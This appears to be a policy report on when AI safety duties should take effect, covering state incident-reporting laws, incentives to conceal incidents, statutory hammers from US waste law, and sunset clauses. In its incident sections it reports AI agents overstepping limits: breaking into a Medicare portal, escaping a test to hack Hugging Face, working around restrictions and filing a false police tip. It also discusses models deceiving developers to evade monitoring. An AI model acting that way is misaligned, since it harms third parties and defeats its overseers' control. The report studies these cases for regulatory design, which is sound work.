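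When a qualifying event occurs, an incident-based trigger works only if four steps follow: someone detects the event, someone recognizes that it meets the legal definition, the developer reports it, and the heavier duty takes effect. The developer largely controls detection, classification and reporting. Because every step must succeed, failure rates compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of qualifying events would bring the heavier duty (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

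The reporting rules in the enacted state laws show how the early steps of an incident trigger would work, but none of these laws requires heavier duties after an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each developer's report and allows it to pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not impose heavier duties on the developer because of the report. Illinois has much the same arrangement. New York's regulator may add information requirements after an incident but does not have to.

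### Definitions and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

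Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, these laws would not require its developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. California's bill was once broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that amendments meant to satisfy opponents had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York and Illinois then adopted the narrower wording.

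Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death after a chatbot's bad advice could qualify in the EU, but in the three states it would qualify only if it also involved compromised model weights or a loss of control.

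| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
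| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

The EU code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's rule. When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. A California developer could investigate for weeks before conceding that it had "discovered" a critical safety incident. The reasonable-belief standard in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education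 (RAISE) Act* leaves less room for such a delay.

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority when such an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. The event must already be a critical safety incident, so except in cases of deception, the fastest deadline applies only when harm has already happened and more is imminent.

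### A stress test of the criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they should. They drew up 27 candidate considerations from AI rules, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, then reduced them to eight criteria arranged as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the event, whether the event is on a short list of those that always call for escalation, whether it shares a root cause with earlier events, how severe the harm was, and whether the event was a near miss. Each incident is escalated to international coordination, prompts an alert, or is discarded.

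The researchers then ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, as in a tabletop exercise. They asked whether the framework would have escalated each incident, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents led to escalation and two to an alert, and three were discarded.

The framework worked well on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked less well on harm that builds up over time. Users of the Grok image generator made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at the peak, and the framework escalated the case only because one criterion let assessors treat the images as a group. The study is not quite consistent on this point, because it reports that the grouped cases passed the severity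 test, but also that neither the images nor a case about chatbots and mental illness reached the required level in any single category of harm.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the triggers in the EU AI Act and SB 53 require harm to have occurred in most cases, and that only SB 53's deception clause clearly applies earlier. A trigger that requires harm comes too late when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can observe both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon but be unable to learn what that person did next. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

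The study assessed the incidents under its own framework, not the statutes, so its criticism of SB 53 and the EU Act is based on reading their text. Ten incidents is a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The study also quotes SB 53's definition from the chapter on whistleblowers, which includes property damage after a theft of weights. The definition that governs reporting omits property damage from that clause, so the study's criticism is, if anything, too mild.

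The other weaknesses they identify would also affect a trigger for heavier duties. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related events. Its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but very high. The EU's reference to infringements of fundamental rights is so broad that a developer's engineers could hardly monitor for them. EU rules on digital resilience in finance fall between the two. They use several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours, and require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

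### The Medicare breach and other cases from 2026

One real test case for such triggers is an incident involving an OpenAI agent on June 19, 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that an internal agent without the usual public safeguards had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

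This breach was almost certainly not a critical safety incident under the state definitions. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights. Even if the breach counts as a loss of control, it caused no known death or injury, and the damage was far below the catastrophic scale. The agent attacked a third party, and the published account does not suggest that it deceived OpenAI. The EU definition is looser, but it would also be difficult to apply without any personal data or serious damage.

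Disclosure took 83 days. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and said it should have handled its response better.

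If the breach had been reportable, New York's law had already been in force, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on August 12, the report would have been due on August 15 in New York and August 27 in California. Those deadlines would have cut the total delay to 57 and 69 days, respectively. Faster detection would have helped more than a faster deadline, because 54 of those days came before the discovery. The report would also have gone to an American state agency, since none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim.

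Anthropic disclosed its own cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police learned of the tip only after about two months, a delay they called "unacceptable".

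These cases come somewhat closer to meeting the deception clause. But a model can work around a restriction without deceiving anyone, and the clause covers only deception aimed at the developer's own controls. The behavior must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which a spam tip does not. Haiku is also a small model and may have been trained with too little computation to count as a frontier model. Someone could still argue that a habit of evading restrictions is how a loss of control begins. But an employee of the developer would be the first to weigh that argument, and the developer would have a strong reason to reject it if accepting it meant an expensive audit.

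OpenAI's models had also escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover that hack either. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener considers this a mistake. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, but lowering it might not have been enough. Without a death or injury, coverage would still have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI to escape. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

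### The incentive to conceal

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents when disclosure brought no heavier legal duties. An incident trigger would change that. Let T be the cost of the duties that follow a report, q the probability that a concealed incident comes to light, and F the fine for concealing it. A company that reports pays T for certain, and one that conceals pays qF on average. Looking only at these costs, reporting pays when

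qF > T

If the duties cost $50 million and one concealed incident in five comes to light, F has to exceed $250 million.

The state fines are far smaller. At q = 0.2, the $1 million maximum for a first violation gives a company reason to report only if the resulting duties cost less than $200,000. That limit rises to $600,000 at the $3 million maximum that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations. Even if discovery were certain, neither fine would give a company reason to accept a $50 million duty. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis, but even the original amount would have deterred concealment only where the duties cost less than $2 million. A false statement about the incident could add violations, but it would take a great many for the fines to reach $250 million.

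Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty sections of all three laws cover only large developers, so smaller ones face no penalty under these laws for failing to report.

The simple formula is a little too pessimistic, because a company whose concealment fails will probably have to accept the heavier duties anyway. Reporting then pays when

q(F + T) > T, or F > T(1 − q)/q

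With the same numbers, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Getting caught also brings lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment, which may matter far more than the fine to a famous company. A legislature could not count on these losses to reach $200 million every time, but it could set the fine as a share of revenue. A fine of 3% of revenue exceeds $250 million for any company with revenue above about $8.3 billion.

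Large fines for concealing incidents don't stop a company from choosing not to look for them. In all three states, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face hack. If an incident triggered duties costing $50 million, a cautious lawyer might advise against such a search. A law with an incident trigger therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs, with penalties for failing to do so.

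### Making reports more likely

An employee who knows about a concealed incident can make its discovery much more likely. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees who tell the attorney general about a violation of its act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Illinois General Assembly copied the ban on retaliation but left out the rule on proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

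SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But gaps in SB 53's definition of an incident also limit whistleblower protection. Keeping quiet about the Medicare breach, for example, would probably not have violated SB 53, so an employee who revealed it might have had no protection under that act.

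Outsiders are a weaker check. Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. State agencies receive summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data. All three laws let the public report incidents, but the agencies may ignore those reports. Victims may also not notice an incident, and Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI's email. Illinois's annual audits could help from 2028 because auditors will see unredacted documents, but the audits cover the act's provisions on safety frameworks, not those on incident reporting. Auditors would be more likely to find unreported incidents if they sampled agent logs at random.

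Legislators could also promise not to punish a company for what it truthfully discloses. Gomez and colleagues cite the no-blame principle that aviation investigators follow as a model for learning from near misses. Immunity from fines would help a company whose report revealed that it had broken its own safety framework. But it would not change the main calculation, because most of T comes from the heavier duties.

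Lighter duties for companies that report incidents would strengthen the incentive to report. Suppose a company that reports faces duties costing T₁, and one caught concealing faces the full $50 million plus a $1 million fine. If the probability of being caught is q = 0.2, reporting is cheaper on average when T₁ is below 0.2 × 51, or $10.2 million. With a discount that large, even California's present fine would be sufficient. But a developer's honesty doesn't make its model less dangerous, so the discount should apply to costs such as fees, repeated inspections and the length of supervision, while any safeguard needed to contain the model should apply in full. If that safeguard alone costs more than $10.2 million, the discount cannot make reporting cheaper than concealment.

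### Near misses and patterns

A trigger can also take effect before anyone is hurt. The simplest version is a short list of events that always count, as smallpox does for the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues list three: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The state laws cover similar categories but require harm, so a legislature could create most of this trigger by deleting a few words from the existing definitions.

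Such a list would have required immediate reporting of stolen model weights, and perhaps of the Hugging Face escape. Whether it would have covered the Medicare breach is less certain, since OpenAI might have argued that it could have stopped the agent at any time. A clause on unauthorized access to outside computer systems would clearly cover that breach and be easier to apply than "loss of control".

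Near misses, events in which only luck or intervention prevented harm, are harder to define. The study found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report them. Its own framework sent an alert about a database that exposed 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents, although the damage so far was modest. It discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved. A near-miss rule that requires proof of AI's role will miss cases like the ricin plot, but accepting suspicion will produce many false alarms. A single near miss should therefore probably lead to nothing heavier than a for-cause examination, with emergency orders reserved for a finding of imminent risk.

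Several near misses with the same cause are stronger evidence than one. A statute might require an audit after a developer reports three cases of agents breaking into outside systems within a year. But a fixed count would treat careful companies unfairly, because a developer that searches its logs will find more cases than one that does not. It would also trigger an audit of a developer whose safety was improving, such as one that had three cases in one billion agent runs last year and six in four billion this year, which is half the rate.

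Gomez and colleagues favor thresholds based on an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm, which is roughly how banks monitor fraud. This would also cover harms with no clear beginning, such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, for which an estimated 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors. A regulator needs to know the normal rate to recognize an abnormal one, so developers would have to agree on categories and report continuously. Too few incidents have been recorded so far to set a reliable baseline. A legislature could require near-miss reports now and let an agency set the threshold once it had received enough of them, but there would be no trigger until the agency acted.

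## Start dates and default rules that take effect if regulators do not act

A legislature that expects an agency to stall can make binding duties start on a set date. Dates are the easiest triggers to draft, because companies cannot hide them and no test is needed to show that they have arrived. But a date is not tied to the level of danger, so legislators have to guess, years ahead, when a duty will be needed and when companies and regulators will be ready for it.

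Dated clauses differ most in what happens if everyone does nothing, which largely determines who gains by stalling.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date | The duty begins | Opponents, if they can pass a postponement in time |
| Optional power to make rules after a deadline | No new rules appear | Companies that prefer vague duties to specific ones |
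| Default rule (hammer) | A strict rule in the statute applies | Companies that would find the default cheaper than the agency's rule |
| Start date that depends on a condition | The duty never begins | Every company the duty would bind |
| Conditional start with a final date | The duty begins on the final date | The same companies, but only until that date |

### Audits in Illinois from 2028

The simplest design is a duty that takes effect some time after legislators enact it. Illinois SB 315, for example, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

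Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the Illinois General Assembly limited the compliance check to one section, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Because that section applies to frontier models, the auditor does not have to examine a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real authority over compliance. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should get a clean report.

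Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.

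The audit report must explain any material deviation from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The developer keeps the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. A developer that skips an audit risks the act's ordinary fines. An unfavorable report triggers no heavier duty, although the attorney general could use it to pursue a developer for breaking its own framework.

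The wait has a practical purpose. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that it leaves about a year and a half to build up auditing expertise. Opponents can use the same time to seek a repeal or a postponement, but they have to assemble a majority, which supporters of the audits only have to block.

California came close to requiring audits from a fixed date, but neither version of the bill described here became law. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a much stricter duty than the one in Illinois. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The version Governor Newsom vetoed would have started in 2026 but required only an annual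 audit of compliance, with no certificate before release.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting January 1, 2030. Legislators removed them in early September 2025, shortly before the final vote, in amendments meant to reduce opposition. Technology companies had long argued that compulsory outside audits were too burdensome. The distant date evidently did not reassure them, and it may have made the audits easier to drop. When a duty is more than four years away, no auditors are earning money from it and no officials have planned around it, so supporters who need votes now will probably give it up first.

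### The hazardous-waste hammers

A fixed start date works only if legislators can write the whole duty in advance. If they need an agency to write the technical details, the agency may never do it. To address this, the statute can include a strict default rule, often called a hammer, that applies if the agency misses its deadline.

The best-known hammers, or default rules that take effect if regulators do not act, come from American waste law. By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had been slow to regulate the disposal of hazardous waste. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* (U.S. Congress, 1984) set dates on which the land disposal of whole groups of waste would become illegal. After the date for a given waste, a company could bury it only if the company had treated it to EPA's standard or could show with reasonable certainty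 that nothing hazardous would migrate from the site while the waste remained dangerous. If EPA had set no standard, only the second and much harder option was left.

| Deadline | Wastes | If EPA set no standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 8, 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Ban | EPA issued standards the day before |
| July 8, 1987 | The "California list", including liquids with cyanides, metals or strong acids | Ban above set concentrations | EPA issued some standards that day; the statutory ban took effect for other wastes |
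| August 8, 1988 | First third of the remaining listed wastes | Soft hammer | EPA set standards for some; the soft hammer fell on the rest |
| June 8, 1989 | Second third | Soft hammer | Same |
| May 8, 1990 | Everything left | Ban on all land disposal | EPA issued the last standards that day |

The "soft" hammer of 1988 and 1989 restricted disposal without banning it. As EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) explains, untreated waste could still go into a landfill or surface pond if the site met the requirements for new facilities, which normally meant at least two liners and a leak collection system. The company that produced the waste also had to certify that it had looked for treatment capacity and had no better practical option. The soft hammer did not apply to injection into deep wells. The "hard" hammer of May 1990 would have banned all of these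 disposal methods for any waste that still had no standard.

EPA's own notices show that it missed the 1988 and 1989 deadlines for some wastes and that the soft hammer, the milder default, took effect for them. Some legal scholars nonetheless credit EPA with finishing every category on time. EPA cleared the backlog only when the hard hammer was about to take effect, setting the remaining standards in *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990). The pattern suggests that a mild default is easier for an agency to tolerate, although EPA may also have left the hardest wastes until last.

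The ban that took effect in 1987 was workable because Congress had written numbers into it, such as 500 milligrams of lead per liter. A default rule has to work without guidance from the agency, since it applies when the agency has issued none. Even a small ambiguity can lead to litigation. The soft hammer required "such facility" to meet the standards for new sites, and parties disputed whether this meant the whole site or the individual landfill unit. A federal appeals court upheld EPA's reading that it meant the unit.

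Congress also let EPA delay a ban for up to two years nationally if companies had nowhere to treat their waste, and then grant individual companies one more year, renewable once. Any landfill or pond that took the waste during an extension still had to meet the standards for new sites, a lighter restriction than the ban. In 1990, EPA used this power to give companies three more months because treatment capacity that nominally existed was not immediately available. Wastes that needed new capacity had until May 1992, according to the agency's press release (EPA, 1990).

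### Speed and quality

The same statute gave EPA six months to decide whether to ban land disposal of any waste it listed as hazardous after 1984, but it included no hammer for these wastes, so no ban would take effect automatically if EPA was late. EPA missed the deadline, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency then agreed to a schedule under a consent decree and issued the outstanding rules in four phases between 1991 and 1998.

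This comparison falls short of a controlled experiment, even though the same agency was doing the same kind of work, because EPA had only six months for the new listings and two to five and a half years for the older wastes. The hammers may also have caused part of the delay by drawing staff away from the new listings. Porter (1986), then the EPA official in charge of solid waste, counted 72 deadlines in the 1984 law, 58 of which required action within two and a half years. He described the hammers as typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

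Ordinary deadlines have a poor record elsewhere too. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* cites a study of federal rules from 1988 to 2003 in which agencies met only about 27% of their statutory deadlines. Deadlines sped up rules by about 100 days on average. Hammers, the default rules that take effect if an agency does not act, appear to work considerably better, but with some loss of quality. Under a 1990 food-labeling law, the agency's proposed rules would become final if it did not finish within 24 months. A case study found that this hammer prompted the agency to act, but that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

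It is harder to judge whether haste damaged the waste rules. A court found that the 1990 rule did not require enough treatment of some wastes, but in 1996 Congress passed a law to restore EPA's original approach to certain wastewaters (EPA, 1996). This is some evidence that the rule was rushed, but it could equally reflect an ordinary disagreement about how much treatment was worth paying for.

### How a default changes the incentive to stall

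Scholars first valued statutory hammers, default rules that take effect if an agency does not act, as a way to discipline agencies. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, thinks they now matter more for their effect on regulated companies. A company that gets a rule struck down would normally return to having no rule, but a default may leave it with something worse than the rule it challenged. Lipton names AI as a field where Congress will be tempted to leave the hard decisions to agencies.

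Lipton compares two parts of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the statute that would take effect if a new consumer bureau missed an 18-month deadline. Lenders supplied data, the bureau adjusted its fee limits for small loans, and nobody sued. Mortgage groups later asked the Supreme Court to leave the rules in place. For debit cards, Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that merchants pay "reasonable and proportional" to cost, but set no figure. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the transaction. A district court struck down the rule in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

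The comparison offers some support for the theory, but less than Lipton implies. Banks had the most to gain from a return to unregulated fees, but merchants brought the lawsuits because they wanted a lower cap. The Fed may have raised its figure for the cap because it feared a lawsuit from banks, though Lipton offers this only as a possibility. A strict default would still have helped, because merchants who won in court would not have risked being left with no cap.

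A simple inequality shows when a company should want the agency to finish. Let R be the cost of complying with the agency's rule, D the cost of complying with the default, and c the probability that the default will really apply if the agency is late. The company is better off with a timely rule when

cD > R

If R is $10 million and D is $40 million, c has to exceed 25%. Doubling D to $80 million lowers that threshold to 12.5%, but legislators are also more likely to suspend a harsher default at the last moment. If doubling D cut c from 30% to 10%, the company would switch from wanting the rule to hoping for delay.

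A ban on releasing any new frontier model until an agency had written testing rules would make D very large, and few companies would believe the ban would take effect. The waste law used a better sequence, imposing a tolerable restriction first and a ban later. An AI statute could similarly require outside tests, on terms written into the law, if the agency missed its first deadline, and restrict releases only if it missed a second deadline a year or two later.

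A hammer, meaning a default rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, does not protect against an agency that meets the deadline with an empty rule. Congress partly guarded against this in 1984 by requiring treatment that would "substantially diminish" a waste's toxicity or its likelihood of spreading, which gave courts a standard to enforce. An AI hammer would need a similar minimum standard, or an administration hostile to regulation could avoid the default by issuing a rule that requires almost nothing.

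### Europe's optional power

Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act set May 2, 2025 as the deadline for the code of practice on general-purpose models. If the code could not be finished by August 2, 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the European Commission "may" impose common rules by implementing act, a form of EU regulation that member states' representatives vote on. Because this power is optional, no rules would have applied automatically.

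The word "may" in a clause like this can leave the government free not to act. The Congressional Research Service describes a US case in which conservationists tried to make a fisheries agency protect river herring. They lost because the statute said only that the government "may" prepare a plan if a regional council failed to.

The code appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late, and the Commission found it adequate on August 1, one day before it could have imposed binding rules instead. That threat may have helped get the code finished, but so did a fixed start date elsewhere in the Act. Developers' basic duties were due to begin on August 2 with or without a code, and without one they would have had no agreed way to show that they had met those duties. Cautious companies therefore had a reason to want the code finished. Companies that preferred to interpret vague duties for themselves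 had less reason to hurry, particularly as the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions for another year.

### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

Some proposals replace the start date with a readiness condition. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they see these triggers as a way to reduce that disagreement. If AI can cheaply run evaluations, write transparency reports and monitor for incidents, a rule that would severely burden a small company today may cost it little in a few years.

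One example bill would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain models without authorization. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computation to train and that raised a non-expert's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halved the cost. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per evaluation and be available to every company on fair terms. All the numbers are illustrative.

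The main danger, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the harmful ability may arrive before the tool that detects it. They also warn that someone could use such a tool as a training signal for a model that designs pathogens. Automation will not much reduce some costs, including those of physical security for data centers, tests that need human participants and compulsory waiting periods.

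The accuracy condition may be hard to meet. If a tool is tested on n dangerous models and misses none, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need around 300 models already known to help people make pathogens, and it would be dangerous for that many to exist. Testers could make variants of a few models, but these would be too similar to count as 300 separate trials. If a legislature copied the clause with these numbers, its law might never take effect.

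Delay would then benefit everyone the law was meant to bind. The proposal gives software companies a reason to build compliance tools, since the law would create customers for them. But a large developer well placed to build the best tool could keep it private or charge $12,000 for it, and either choice would keep the duty from starting. The Secretary also has no deadline for making the determination. A final date after which the rule applies whether or not the tools are ready would limit all of these problems, but it would remove the guarantee about cost that makes the idea attractive.

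### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, start when a condition was met or on a final date, whichever came first. The proposal was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The conditional start did not cover the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

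Under the proposal, the rules would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. If the Commission did not confirm this, the rules would have begun on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in products.

Parliament and the member states both preferred certainty. On May 7, 2026, their negotiators agreed to drop the condition and turn the two final dates into fixed start dates, and the final text kept them. Companies gained 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products, and unlike under the proposal, they know when they must be ready. But the fixed dates are the latest that the Commission's version allowed. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules for hiring software would have applied from July, about five months sooner than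 they now will.

The fixed date also changes who gains if the standards are late again. Companies help write the standards through national standards bodies, and under the Commission's proposal, slow drafting would have postponed their own duties. With a fixed date, slow drafting leaves them to comply without a standard to follow, so they have a reason to finish. But the original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and legislators moved it when the standards were late, so companies can reasonably put c below 1 next time.

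The original date put pressure on the negotiators, because without a new law the high-risk rules would have applied on schedule. But they agreed on a delay less than six months after the Commission's proposal. In Illinois, opponents of the audits had almost eighteen months after the governor signed the act.

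## Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the law on a set date, but the law continues whatever the reviewer finds. Legislators could also write a review clause that tightens duties on the set date unless somebody decides otherwise.

| Clause | If nobody acts | Who must win a vote |
|---|---|---|
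| Sunset | The law ends | Supporters, to keep it |
| Review | The law stays as it is | Whoever wants to change it |
| Review with a stricter default | The duties tighten | Opponents, to stop the tightening |

In the US Congress, a bill normally needs a majority of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. The side that needs to pass a bill is therefore at a serious disadvantage.

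### Three years in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which limited most of its frontier AI rules to three years. The draft would have given large developers duties much like California's and required twice-yearly audits by federally licensed independent verification organizations. It would also have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this ban could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

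| Provision | Years one to three | Year four, if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports to the federal government | In force | End |
| IVO audits | Begin by the end of year one | End |
| State laws on developing AI models | Unenforceable | Enforceable again |
| Federal protection for AI whistleblowers | In force | Continues |

Preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it, so state laws could return when the preemption expired. But they would return unchanged, because the draft also forbade states to "establish" new laws on the subject. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, California would have entered 2030 with the law it wrote in 2025. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029 a greater loss than the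 existing ones. In a June letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), state lawmakers similarly complained that the ban would tie their hands "at a moment of rapid technological transformation".

The whistleblower protection would have outlasted most of the federal duties that a frontier developer could violate. Because it covered people who reported violations of federal law on AI, it would then have applied to far fewer kinds of report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows a similar mismatch in funding, since the draft would have made the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, permanent in law but authorized its $100 million a year only for 2027 to 2029.

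When the duties and the preemption end on the same day, each side loses something if both lapse. A company that blocked renewal to escape audits would also lose its protection from state law. However, each part had its own sunset clause, so a later Congress could have renewed the preemption and let the audits lapse. To prevent this, supporters of the audits would have needed a clause making the preemption depend on the audits, and a later majority could still have rewritten that clause.

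A separate clause in the draft ended the Commerce Department's power to write transparency rules after three years and did not mention renewal. A bill that extended only the transparency section would have kept the duties in force but left the department unable to update the rules.

The sponsors abandoned the time limits within two months. On July 23 they introduced a narrower successor. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill as developed from the earlier framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no end date for its transparency duties or its preemption, so states could not count on regaining their powers in year four, or companies on the duties ending.

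### Nine years, and reviews along the way

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a much longer limit of nine years, after which its federal regime would end unless Congress renewed it. Reviews of how well each function was working would be staggered over the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would examine every function before the nine years were up. Meanwhile, the regulator would periodically revise the minimum safety standards but could only raise them.

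This design is better for learning than the three-year draft, because someone has to gather evidence on each function before Congress votes. But although the reviews are staggered, all the functions share one deadline, so a failed renewal would end the standards, the inspections and the disclosure program together, including any that the reviewers had found to work well.

California's SB 53 relies on review alone. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The first recommendation can draw on McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the compute threshold, which is direct evidence that the definition is out of date. Even if legislators act on that recommendation in 2027, a new California statute normally takes effect the following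 January, so an annual review can easily take two years to change what a developer must do.

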